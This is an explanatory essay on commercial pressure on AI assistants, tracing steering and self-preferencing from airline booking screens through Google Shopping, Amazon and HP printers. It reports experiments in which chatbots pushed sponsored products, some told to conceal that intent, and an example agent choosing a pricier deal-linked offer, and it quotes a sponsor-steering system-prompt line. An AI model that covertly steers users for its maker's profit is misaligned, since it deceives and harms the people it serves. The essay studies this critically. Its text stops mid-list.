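# Commercial pressure on AI assistants and what earlier products that served their makers predict

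## How a product can work against the person using it

Many products and services make choices on someone's behalf. A broker picks a mortgage, a search engine picks pages, and an AI assistant such as ChatGPT picks a flight or a camera. People usually assume that these choices serve them, and they are often right. But the company behind the product may earn more from one choice than from another, or a seller may pay to be chosen. The product can then work against its user while appearing just as helpful.

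The problem is much older than software. In 1948 the American Medical Association complained that some eye doctors sent patients to opticians who gave the doctors part of the fee, rather than to the opticians who did the best work. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011), a study of paid advice, quotes the complaint. The patients got their glasses, but they didn't know about the payment and couldn't compare their lenses with the ones a better optician would have made.

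### The basic terms

The eye doctors had a *conflict of interest* because they advised people and stood to gain by serving them worse. Such a conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. *Steering* is acting on it by moving a user towards an option because it pays the adviser or the *maker* (the company that builds or runs the product) more, rather than because it suits the user. The finance industry calls it *misselling* when steering ends in a sale that does not fit the customer's needs. The same economists, Inderst and Ottaviani, studied this earlier in *Misselling through Agents* (2009).

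A *paid placement* is a position in a list, an answer or a page that a seller has bought. *Self-preferencing* requires no outside money. A company ranks or recommends its own products above rivals' for reasons other than merit. *Lock-in* takes effect later. Design or contract terms make it difficult or expensive to leave a product, or to use it with other firms' products, so a user who notices bad treatment may put up with it.

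The absence of all this in an AI system is called loyalty. In *AI loyalty*, written when Siri and Alexa were the assistants most people knew, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts the user's interests first. That is a standard for designers. As a standard for behaviour, *assistant loyalty* is the degree to which an assistant acts for its user when the user's interest differs from the maker's or a sponsor's. If the cheapest flight also pays the best commission, loyal and disloyal assistants recommend the same flight, so the recommendation doesn't show whether an assistant is loyal.

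An assistant's loyalty to its user also has limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a user who has promised the same evening to his wife and to a visiting secretary-general. His loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a loyal assistant would adopt its user's manners and values as well as run the user's errands, and would give some minimum weight to other people's interests. They also concede that "best interest" is hard to define in law, because one person's interests can conflict with each other.

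They argue that revenue that depends on how the assistant operates, such as a commission on each sale, is likely to pull against the user. They also argue that revenue that depends only on people having the assistant, such as the price of a phone or a subscription, removes the conflict, but this is too hopeful. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which applies to AI developers the legal duty that binds doctors and lawyers to put their clients first, finds a conflict wherever a developer profits from keeping users engaged and also controls the assistant's training, persona and memory. A subscription business can easily meet both conditions, because people who use a service heavily tend to renew it.

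### Why users often cannot tell

A product can work against its user unnoticed, most simply because the user doesn't see the options it leaves out. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks such as searching and buying as well as answering questions. A user asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed every instruction, and the user has the item within budget. Riedl and Desai use the case to separate loyalty from helpfulness, the quality AI companies usually train for. In their account, this agent was helpful, but a human agent who did the same would have broken the law of agency.

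Some advice stays hard to judge even after the customer has acted on it. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. With a *credence good*, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may never find out. The standard example is car repair, where the car runs again but the owner can't tell whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that this worry remains after the customer has paid. Much of the advice people ask an assistant for about their health, money or legal troubles is a credence good. Help finding a flight strictly isn't, since a traveller could search again elsewhere,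 but few people who ask for help with a search intend to repeat it themselves.

Other costs become clear only after the purchase. The standard example is a printer that is cheap to buy but expensive to fill with ink. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson show that such *shrouded costs* can survive even in highly competitive markets where advertising is free. If all buyers were fully rational, they would assume that a hidden price is high, and a firm would gain nothing by hiding it. Hiding it becomes profitable when some buyers are unaware, and an honest rival may not win customers by exposing the practice. Suppose, for illustration, that a company sells a printer for $20 below cost and recovers the money on ink. A customer who learns this does best to buy the subsidised printer and do most of their printing at the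 office, so the rival who informed them makes no sale.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that show how seldom people notice an assistant steering them. In these experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to push those titles, 61.2% of readers chose one, compared with 22.4% when a search page only ranked them higher. Only 22.3% of the chatbot's readers reported any bias, and that fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent. Readers who did suspect something could usually name the promoted book, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious in the first place. Because sponsorship was assigned at random, the sponsored books were no worse on average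 than the rest, so the experiments show little about how much steering harms people.

### When steering pays

A conflict of interest is a temptation, and many advisers resist it. Inderst and Ottaviani's model of commissions gives the conditions under which one would not. A customer will buy product A or product B, and the adviser privately puts the chance that A is the better fit at *q*. The sellers pay the adviser commissions *a* and *b* on a sale. The adviser is also better off by an amount *w* when the customer ends up with the right product. That concern can come from fines for bad advice, from the fear of losing a licence and the future commissions that go with it, or from professional conscience. Comparing the two expected payoffs, the adviser recommends A whenever

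*q* ≥ 1/2 − (*a* − *b*) / 2*w*.

If products A and B pay equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever is more likely to suit the customer. Suppose recommending the more suitable product is worth $100 to the adviser, and A pays $40 more than B. The adviser will then recommend A as long as it has at least a 30% chance of being the better product, down from 50% with equal commissions. Once the extra commission exceeds the value the adviser places on a suitable recommendation, the adviser will recommend A even when certain that B is better.

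That extreme case yields a rule simple enough to carry from one industry to another. In the version of the model where conscience does the work, *w* is a fixed fraction of what the customer loses by getting the wrong product. Let the fraction cover lost trade and penalties as well, and call it λ (lambda): what a dollar of harm to the user costs the adviser. Steering then pays when

extra commission > λ × the user's loss.

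This is the *steering condition*. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures to which it can be applied. In the paper's tests, an AI travel assistant chose between ordinary flights from New York to Mumbai at $500 to $699 and sponsored ones at $1,200 to $1,500. In some runs, the booking company earned a commission of 1, 10 or 20%. If a $600 flight pays no commission and an equally good sponsored flight at $1,350 pays 10%, the company gains $135 by selling the sponsored flight and the traveller loses $750. Steering is then profitable if λ is below 135/750, or 0.18, meaning that each dollar of harm to the traveller costs the company less than 18 cents. The threshold falls to 0.018 at a 1% commission and rises to 0.36 at 20%.

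The term on the left is the *extra* commission, which is zero when both sellers pay the same amount. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, two equally efficient sellers end up doing this, and the advice is unbiased however little the adviser cares about the customer. But if both airlines pay the same *rate*, say 10%, the more expensive ticket still brings in $75 more, and the adviser gains by steering whenever λ is below 0.10. Recommending the more expensive ticket isn't always steering. If a shorter layover is worth $800 to this traveller, the $1,350 flight is the right recommendation and the commission has done no harm.

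The result depends mostly on λ, which depends heavily on whether users can tell they have been harmed. Ignoring conscience, suppose that one overcharged traveller in ten finds out, and that every dollar of discovered harm costs the company $1.50 in refunds and lost bookings. Then λ is 0.15, and steering pays at a 10% commission. If one in five finds out, λ is 0.30 and steering no longer pays. Omitted options, credence goods and shrouded costs all keep discovery rare, and lock-in weakens the response of users who do find out. The condition is crude because it treats the sale as certain, when a real traveller may refuse to pay $1,350 and book elsewhere. It also gives all users the same λ, although a travel agent's complaint will matter more to the company than a tourist's.

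A company can steer its users without anyone doing this calculation. Companies tune their products with A/B tests, which show two versions to different users and keep the one that sells more. *TourMart* (2026), a proposal for auditing travel assistants, points out that such a test cannot distinguish a message that finds the traveller a better match from one that pushes a worse match with a higher commission, because both raise bookings. The company measures the left side of the inequality every day but rarely measures the right side. *Misselling through Agents* describes a similar problem with human sales staff, in which paying them well to find customers also tempts them to recommend the product to everyone they find, even though the firm may later pay for the bad sales.

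### Where a commercial interest can enter an assistant

An AI assistant can work against its user in at least five ways, while an eye doctor can work against a patient only through the referral. One of the five is through the *system prompt*, the instructions that the company deploying a model gives it before the user's first message. Users do not normally see these instructions.

| Place | How a commercial interest gets in | What the user sees |
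|---|---|---|
| Training | The maker rewards answers that raise sales or prolong conversations | A general habit, with no single answer to object to |
| System prompt | The deploying company asks the model to favour certain sellers | Nothing, unless the model mentions it |
| Tools and data | The assistant consults one booking service and not another, or a search index that scores paying sellers higher | Only what the chosen source offers |
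| Ranking of options | Commission counts towards the order | A list, without the reasons for its order |
| Screen around the answer | The company sells adverts or adds product cards and "buy" buttons | The advert, usually with a label |

Most of the open commerce takes place in the bottom row. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the major assistants' public documentation in May 2026. They found that the documentation for assistants with adverts, including ChatGPT, described the adverts as labelled and separate from the answer. The rows above are harder to inspect.

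A developer can tell an assistant to favor sponsors in a single sentence of its system prompt. One that Wu and colleagues wrote for their tests reads, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners." Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of February 2025, put the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. Under such an ordering, a model can be disloyal to the user while following its instructions perfectly.

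An assistant's choice of tool may matter more than what it then writes. A biased page of search results still lists a demoted rival further down. Qiu and Mei observe that if an agent queries Expedia but never Booking.com, the comparison omits whatever only Booking.com offers, even if the agent ranks the remaining options honestly. They are also wary of memory, which many assistants keep from one conversation to the next, because a brand preference stored there can influence every later answer at no further cost to anyone.

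There is more argument than evidence about the role of training. Wu and colleagues created conflicts of interest only through prompts. They name training on a commercial reward as another way to create them, but did not test it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* questions whether correcting a model's behaviour afterwards would solve the problem, since the developer would still have an interest in engagement and would still control the next version.

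Sellers can also manipulate an assistant without its maker's consent. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which doctored web pages made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. A maker that refuses all advertising is still exposed to this. Paid advertising, a maker's favoring of its own products, and outside manipulation may look identical in an answer, but they need different remedies. Qiu and Mei identify these as disclosure (telling users that a conflict of interest exists) for advertising, competition law for self-favoring, and better security for manipulation.

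### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to airline booking screens, ink cartridges and chatbots. The first is who paid and for what, which gives the left side of the steering condition. The next three are what users did not see, whether they could have noticed it, and whether they could have left, and these bear on λ. The last is whether anything stopped the product from working against its users, such as a regulator, a court, a competitor, a journalist or the maker's own change of mind.

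Evidence that a product works against its users can come from a court's findings, a company's internal emails, a controlled experiment or a rival's complaint, and these are not equally reliable. Steering that works well also leaves users content and investigators with little to find, so the cases that reached the courts and newspapers probably include a disproportionate number of clumsy attempts.

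## Rankings that favoured their owner, from airline booking screens to Google and Amazon

### Sabre and Apollo

In the early 1980s most Americans who flew bought their tickets from a travel agent, and most agents looked up flights on a terminal supplied by an airline. American Airlines owned Sabre, the largest of these computer reservation systems, and United owned Apollo. The agent typed in two cities, a date and a preferred time. The system searched the schedules of many airlines, including its owner's rivals, and listed the flights a few to a screen.

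Travel agents had a customer waiting, so they rarely read far. In *Hard Landing* (1995), a history of the airline business, Thomas Petzinger reports that American Airlines studied this in 1982 and found that agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum put the first-screen figure at 90% and note that a screen held only two to five options.

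Sabre ranked flights by a formula that weighted how close a departure was to the requested time, how long the journey took and whether the passenger had to change planes. American could adjust the weights to favour its own flights, and the list would still look reasonable. In Petzinger's account, the airline grew bolder with each success. In late 1981 a low-fare newcomer, New York Air, began flying from LaGuardia to Detroit in competition with American. Its flights soon sank to the bottom of Sabre's screen, its bookings all but stopped, and it went from eight Detroit flights a day to none. On another occasion, Sabre withheld Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where Continental competed with American, so travel agents couldn't find those fares even by reading every screen.

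Travellers were even less able to notice, because they usually heard one or two suggestions over the phone, while the agent at least saw a list. A suspicious agent could ring another airline, but that took time and the agent earned a commission either way.

Robert Crandall, then American's president and later its chief executive, told Congress in 1983 that the preferential display of American's flights, with the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place". Investigators rarely get such good evidence of a company's motive. Crandall could be frank because the practice was still legal, and he defended it as a fair return on the money American had spent building Sabre. American was entitled to a return, but it could have earned one openly by charging other airlines for each booking. Such fees later became booking systems' main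 source of revenue.

The steering condition applies to self-preferencing if we replace the extra commission with the owner's extra profit. Suppose a passenger in an otherwise empty seat was worth $80 to American, Sabre collected $2 when an agent booked a rival's flight, and the American flight cost the traveller an extra hour worth $20. American gains $78 by steering and the traveller loses $20, so steering pays unless each dollar of harm to the traveller costs American at least $3.90. Ownership creates a stronger temptation than most commissions do, because an owner can keep nearly the whole value of the sale, while an ordinary commission is only a fraction of the price.

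### The 1984 rule and the biases that survived it

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, adopted the first rules for reservation systems in August 1984. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, it did so because the government had learned that the systems' owners were biasing the displays in their own favour. The board barred systems from using an airline's identity to order the flights in their main displays. United challenged the rules in court and lost in 1985. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over the board's work, kept the rules with some changes in 1992, according to the Federal Register (2004), the US government's official journal.

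Ranking systems that are banned from using an airline's identity can still use other criteria, some of which favour particular airlines almost as well. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a traveller from Phoenix to London who flies to New York on American and changes planes there. A system that prefers *on-line* connections, where the passenger stays with the same airline, will rank American's flight to London above British Airways' flight, even though the traveller has to change planes either way. The formula doesn't include American's name, but it favours airlines with large domestic networks, which the systems' owners had.

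Ranking on-line connections (those between two flights of the same airline) higher partly benefits passengers, since the airline is more likely to look after someone who misses one. That made the preference difficult to ban outright. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) instead required each system to offer one display that did not give all on-line connections a preference.

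Thirteen years after the ban, the department was also considering a complaint about Apollo. By then the system was run by Galileo, whose principal owners were United and US Airways. Galileo had changed how Apollo displayed single-plane flights, which make one or more stops but don't require passengers to change planes. According to the complaint, summarised in the Federal Register (1997), the change benefited United and US Airways at the expense of airlines such as Alaska and Midwest Express, and misled agents and their customers.

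It is hard to say how many bookings the 1984 rule shifted between airlines. Even without a biased display, agents tended to book the airline that supplied their system more often than its schedule alone would explain, which the industry called the halo effect. An agent might trust the owner's information more, know its staff, or earn a bonus for sending it more passengers. An airline could therefore keep much of its sales advantage after losing its advantage on the screen. The rule ended the open practice that Crandall had defended, but it did not ensure that travellers got the best flight.

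By 2004 US airlines had largely sold their stakes in the booking systems, and travellers could compare fares on the web. The Department of Transportation let most of the rules expire on 31 January but kept the ban on display bias for another six months to give the industry time to adjust. It was sensible to weigh the change of ownership, because an independent system that collects much the same fee from every airline has little to gain by selling one airline's ticket over another's. The left side of the steering condition is therefore close to zero.

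A booking system owner with no flights to sell can still reorder the list to punish a supplier in a dispute. American Airlines spun off Sabre in 2000. A decade later, American was encouraging travel agencies to connect directly to its own booking system, which threatened the business of intermediaries such as Sabre. On 5 January 2011, Sabre told agencies that it was biasing its displays against American. Business Travel News reported that American's lawyer said at the later trial that the bias had begun in 2010 and continued after a court ordered Sabre to stop and the Department of Transportation issued a warning. The dates are one side's account, but Sabre's own announcement leaves little doubt that it biased its displays.

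US law now relies on disclosure for airline booking displays. The current rule in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, allows a system to favour particular airlines if it displays a notice at the top of every page of results. The notice must state that the flights are not in neutral order and that certain airlines get preferential treatment. It does not have to show agents or travellers how much better a demoted flight might have been.

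### Paid results and their labels

Web search faced the same problem on a much larger scale. In 1998, as graduate students at Stanford, Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their new search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

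Brin and Page had already seen a major search engine fail to return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advert tied to that search. A better search engine would have made the advert unnecessary and lost the revenue from it. Brin and Page did not show that anyone had arranged this deliberately, but the incentive was enough to worry them, because a search engine that earns money from adverts has less reason to fix a result that makes people click on adverts.

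They also described a subtler bias, in which a search engine could add a small factor to the scores of friendly companies and subtract one from those of competitors. They thought this would be very difficult to detect but could still have a significant effect on the market. Petzinger says American did something similar with Sabre's weights.

Google began selling adverts beside its results in 2000 and, like most of the industry, relied on labels to distinguish the two. In 2001 a consumer group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, that several search engines were selling places in their results without clearly saying so. The FTC's staff took no formal action, but in June 2002 they sent the industry a letter recommending that search engines clearly distinguish paid results from unpaid ones and explain any scheme under which websites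 paid for inclusion.

The staff wrote again in June 2013, telling 24 general and specialised search companies that the features separating adverts from ordinary results had become less noticeable, especially for adverts directly above the results. They asked for more visible shading or borders and for clear text labels placed where people would see them. They also said that search services that read results aloud should announce the adverts at a volume and pace that ordinary listeners can follow.

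Users have long been poor at recognising the labels. *Search Engine Users* (2005), Deborah Fallows's report on a telephone survey for the Pew Internet and American Life Project, found that only 38% of American search users knew there was a difference between paid and unpaid results. About one in six said they could always tell them apart, though this self-reported figure may overstate their ability. For *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2018), Lewandowski and colleagues asked 1,000 German users to mark the adverts and the ordinary results on screenshots of Google results pages. Only a small percentage could do it reliably.

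The wording of the label matters too. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, changed the labels on a search engine's adverts for a random group of users. People who saw "paid advertisements" clicked on about a quarter fewer adverts than those who saw "sponsored links" or "ads". All three labels are accurate, and the search company chooses which to use. If it charges for each click, it loses money by choosing the one people understand best.

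Users who miss the label on an advert aren't always worse off, since the advert may be for the very running shoes they were searching for. But a label can raise λ, the cost to the company of a dollar of harm to the user, only if people notice it and respond. Evidence from search suggests that many don't notice, even when the adverts sit in their own block above an ordinary list.

### Google Shopping

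Labels cover payments from outside, but not a search engine's promotion of its own service. The European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, investigated Google over such promotion from 2010. The dispute concerned comparison shopping sites, which collect prices for a product from many online shops. Google's own comparison site, launched as Froogle and later named Google Shopping, had struggled at first. The Commission later quoted an internal document from 2006 that read "Froogle simply doesn't work".

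According to the Commission, Google changed its strategy from 2008. It placed results from its own comparison service in a box at or near the top of the page, with pictures and prices, while its ranking algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down the ordinary results. Some of these algorithms penalised pages with little original content, and comparison sites consist largely of information from other people's shops. Google's own service had much the same content, but Google did not apply these algorithms to it.

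The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four. On desktop computers, the ten results on the first page generally received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two received about 1%. Moving a result from first place to third cut its clicks by about half, so most of the effect of first place came from the position itself rather than relevance. American Airlines had found the same pattern with travel agents 35 years earlier.

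The traffic figures in the Commission's 2017 announcement of its decision are stark:

| Country | Growth in traffic to Google's comparison service | Sudden fall in traffic to certain rivals |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45-fold | 85% |
| Germany | 35-fold | up to 92% |
| France | 19-fold | 80% |
| Netherlands | 29-fold | not given |
| Spain | 17-fold | not given |
| Italy | 14-fold | not given |

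The sudden drops are better evidence than the growth figures, because a service that starts with few visitors can easily grow many times over. The drops followed Google's demotions, and the Commission said that other factors could not explain them. But they show harm to rivals more directly than harm to shoppers. A shopper who used Google's box might have paid more than necessary, or might have found a good pair of boots sooner.

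Google defended the box as an improvement to search. Its general counsel, Kent Walker, responded to the Commission's 2017 decision by saying that people usually prefer links that take them straight to a product over links to another site where they must search again. Google also argued that showing pictures and prices helped both shoppers and small retailers, and that the Commission had overlooked competition from Amazon and eBay. When the American FTC closed its own inquiry into Google's search results in January 2013, it had similarly concluded that Google could plausibly justify the changes as improvements to its product, even if they hurt rivals.

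The Commission objected to Google applying one set of rules to rivals and another to itself, not to the demotions or the design of the box as such. If people truly disliked comparison sites, Google's own comparison service should have suffered under the same algorithms. Google's financial interest also weakens the appeal to what shoppers prefer. By 2013 it had turned the service in Europe into a paid one, where retailers bid for places and paid when someone clicked. The box therefore combined self-preferencing with paid placement, and each visit Google diverted from a rival could earn it money.

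The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for using its own shopping service to gain an unfair advantage over smaller rivals (Reuters, *Google launches fresh appeal to overturn $2.8 billion fine*, 2022). The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, which BusinessNow.mt called a big victory for the EU's competition chief. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024 (The New Daily, 2024). The judges held that Google's conduct was unlawful in the circumstances of this case, but not that a dominant company may never favour its own products, so other companies could still argue that their circumstances were different.

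The remedy began in late 2017, long before the judgment. Google let rival comparison services bid for places in the shopping box, and ran its own service as a separate business that also had to bid. This put rivals' names back on the first page. The rivals had wanted visitors to their own sites, but the adverts they could buy usually sent shoppers directly to a retailer. They also complained that the auction forced them to hand most of their profit to Google. Shoppers saw much the same adverts as before, with a wider range of company names in small print underneath.

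Private lawsuits may cost Google more. In November 2025 a Berlin court awarded the German comparison site Idealo about €465 million for losses from Google's conduct, though Google could still appeal. Such awards make a biased ranking more expensive, but they raise λ only indirectly because the money goes to rivals and not to shoppers.

### The EU's ban on self-preferencing

The Shopping case took 14 years from investigation to final judgment. The EU wanted something faster, so its Digital Markets Act bans certain conduct in advance. The law applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from others, and regulators no longer have to prove the effect on competition each time.

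Although the ban was set in advance, Google and the European Commission argued for more than two years about what it prohibited. Google had to comply from 7 March 2024. The Commission opened an investigation 18 days later and reached a decision on 23 July 2026. In March 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent, told the Commission that it had made no further changes and that its existing measures complied, according to the Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026).

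Much of the argument was over where a search engine ends and another service begins. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the Commission's test, which asked whether Google was offering something distinct from search, whether other companies offered something similar in its results, and whether Google treated its own version better. A list of links to flights is search, but a box on the results page that lets the user filter and compare flights on the way to buying one is a separate service. Content from a pre-selected group of suppliers can also count as separate, since Google did not find it by searching the web.

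On that test the Commission found that Google favoured nine of its own services, including flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. A search for "play solitaire" showed a playable game that Google had written above the sites that offer the same game. It's hard to see much harm to the person who wanted to play solitaire, and the example shows that a rule about treating companies fairly can apply even where users have little need of protection.

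The fine for search was €460 million. Rijo puts it at 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover, or about eleven hours of revenue, for a breach that lasted 28 months. As a deterrent the order attached to the fine mattered more. Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). (The larger total includes a separate fine over Google's app shop.)

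Google introduced a new layout across the EU on 8 September. In searches for things like hotels, one specialised search engine now appears at the top of the page, followed by two more with fewer details. A row of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants comes below them, without features such as real-time prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* reports Google's claim that this was the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. Google said tests with millions of European users had shown high dissatisfaction, with people retyping their searches to find what they wanted. It also said earlier changes under the law had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%.

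Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google, which also chose how to comply and has an interest in making the law look bad. Google could, in principle, have kept real-time prices and given rivals the same space and tools. Still, the complaint about direct bookings has some merit. If a traveller who used to click through to a hotel now goes to Booking.com or Expedia, the hotel has to pay a commission and may raise its prices. Comparison sites are also paid by companies with a stake in their rankings, as an Australian court had found years earlier in the case of the hotel site Trivago.

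The Commission and Google are in effect arguing about different things. Treating every company equally doesn't guarantee a good ranking for the user, and a ranking that favours its owner can happen to give the user the best result. The Commission's test measures equal treatment, which it can observe from outside. Neither that test nor Google's figures on retyped searches measures how often a traveller ends up with the right hotel at the lowest price.

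The outcome is also unsettled. PYMNTS reports that Google intends to appeal, arguing that some of the changes would make search less useful. Rivals have begun preparing claims for damages, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026). The decision includes no finding on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, or on AI Mode, its conversational version of search. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the European Commission says that talks will continue. Rijo suggests that the reasoning about content from selected suppliers could apply to any feature built mainly on licensed data. The rest of the test would be harder to apply, because a written summary has no later pages of results where an official could find a demoted rival.

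### Amazon's own brands

Other companies sell most of the goods in Amazon's shop, but Amazon also sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, in the same search results and controls their order. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging among other things that it biased its search results to favour its own products over ones that "Amazon knows are of better quality".

Outsiders have found this difficult to test because Amazon's results vary between shoppers, and a researcher's own searches may not resemble those of real shoppers. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay asked a panel of shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and each product's position and characteristics. The economists could then compare Amazon-branded items with others that had similar recorded characteristics, using real searches.

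Amazon's brands ranked higher than observably similar products. Their advantage was 30 to 60% of the prominence that Amazon gave to sponsored products, whose sellers had paid for their places. If an advert lifted a product by ten places, for example, belonging to Amazon would lift it by three to six. On this measure, paid placement affected a shopper's results more than Amazon's preference for its own goods did. However, the adverts were labelled "Sponsored", while no label showed whether an Amazon brand had earned its place.

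For *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) collected over 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites in the US, Europe and elsewhere. Amazon's own products ranked 24 positions better on average than others with similar basic characteristics. This gap was large compared with the equivalent gaps for 142 other popular brands, so it was more than the ordinary advantage of a well-known name.

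One objection to both studies is that Amazon's brands may simply be good value. "Observably similar" products are alike in what a researcher can record, such as price, star rating and number of reviews. They can still differ in ways that Amazon knows about and shoppers care about, including how often people return an item or buy it again. If Amazon Basics batteries cost less than a famous brand and last as long, a ranking that puts them first serves both the shopper and Amazon. Waldfogel takes the objection seriously and warns that comparing ranks in this way may not give convincing evidence of bias. The findings also depend on the measure used. Other researchers measured how visible each offer was across three whole Amazon marketplaces, rather than only in particular searches, and found almost no self-preferencing.

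A more telling comparison would measure how well products sell at the same rank. Suppose Amazon's batteries and a rival's each spend a month in fifth place in the same kinds of search. If Amazon ranks only by what shoppers want, the two should sell about equally well. If Amazon's sell much worse, the company has probably ranked them higher than shoppers' choices justify. This comparison would still leave some doubt, since people may buy a product because it appears near the top and never learn about a better one below.

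It is just as hard to infer a company's intent from its ranking formula. In 2019 Dana Mattioli of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon had adjusted its search system to favour more profitable products, including its own. According to people who worked on the project, the company's lawyers objected to using profit directly, so engineers added other variables as proxies. Amazon denied that it had changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. If the account is right, the method resembles the airline systems' preference for on-line connections, which named no airline but ranked flights in much the same order as a rule that did.

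Amazon's own brands have lost some of their advantage in its search rankings under scrutiny. Waldfogel found that the advantage fell from about 30 positions to about 20 shortly after the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, while the positions of other major brands did not change in the same way. *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* (May, 2025) reports that Amazon's products began disappearing from search results across its global platform that year. The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement was enough to change the ranking, before any fine and beyond the EU's borders. But the FTC sued Amazon in the same month, and the company was already dropping many of its own brands to save money, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

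The FTC's allegation depends on what Amazon knew, which ranking data can't establish. Internal documents and experiments might, because Amazon can see which products shoppers return and can compare different rankings. Access to this internal evidence matters more with Amazon's shopping assistant, which can answer a request with a few products where the search page showed dozens, leaving outsiders fewer ranked products to examine.

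## Printers that reject other makers' ink

A shopper who distrusts Amazon's ranking can scroll down and buy another brand of battery. Owners of some printers have less choice, because their printers check the chip on each ink cartridge and won't print if the chip came from another company. HP, one of the largest printer makers, has also used software updates to block cartridges that had been working in its customers' printers.

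### A cheap printer and expensive ink

An HP inkjet for a home office cost $100 in October 2026 and came with a three-month trial of Instant Ink, HP's cartridge subscription (Wolfe, 2026, *This HP OfficeJet Pro all-in-one is an easy $100 home office upgrade*). A maker can recover the cost of a cheap printer through ink only if owners keep buying its brand.

Rival cartridges cost much less. HP's internal papers put imitations about 30% below its own prices, according to AGCM's *Bollettino n. 6* (2021), which contains a long decision against HP by Italy's competition and consumer authority. Remanufactured cartridges are used HP cartridges that another company has reconditioned and refilled. Компьютерра's *Следующий принтер не будет использовать картриджи, и главная причина — сама HP* (2026), a Russian magazine article, says they usually cost 60 to 70% less than new ones. Suppose, for illustration,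 that the owner of the $100 printer would spend $80 a year on HP ink and keeps the printer for four years:

| Cartridges | Ink over four years | Printer and ink |
|---|---|---|
| HP's own | $320 | $420 |
| Imitations, 30% cheaper | $224 | $324 |
| Remanufactured, 60–70% cheaper | $96–128 | $196–228 |

The printer is less than a quarter of the total cost if the owner uses HP's ink, but its price is what buyers compare in the shop. Remanufactured cartridges would save the owner about $200, twice the price of the printer.

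HP can gain more from blocking a rival's cartridge than the owner loses. If half of the $80 is profit, HP gains $40 a year by keeping a customer who would otherwise buy imitations. The customer loses $24, assuming the imitations print equally well. Under the steering condition, blocking is therefore profitable unless each dollar of harm to the customer costs HP at least $1.67.

### How the printer checks a cartridge

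Many HP cartridges carry a chip similar to the one in a bank card. When someone inserts the cartridge, the printer sends the chip a query and prints only if the response is correct. HP calls this exchange the handshake and keeps its details secret. In a typical system of this kind, the printer sends a random number, the chip combines it with a secret key to calculate a reply, and the printer's *firmware* (its built-in software) checks the reply.

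Another company can pass this check by refilling a used HP cartridge and leaving HP's chip in place, or by making a new chip that gives the correct replies. HP launched Dynamic Security in 2015 to block these new chips by changing the handshake over time, so a rival's chip that works today may fail later.

HP can build such a change into the firmware in advance. On 13 September 2016, some printers that had been working with other companies' cartridges began to reject them. HP later told AGCM that it had not released an update that month to cause this, and that the change was part of Dynamic Security's normal operation. The owners had done nothing that day to trigger the change, so they were unlikely to work out the cause.

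HP can also send a new handshake over the internet. Prink, an Italian cartridge retailer, gave AGCM a video of this happening to an HP OfficeJet 6960 in 2019:

1. The printer's screen offers an update that can improve performance, and the owner accepts it.
2. The printer restarts and still accepts the non-HP cartridges already inside.
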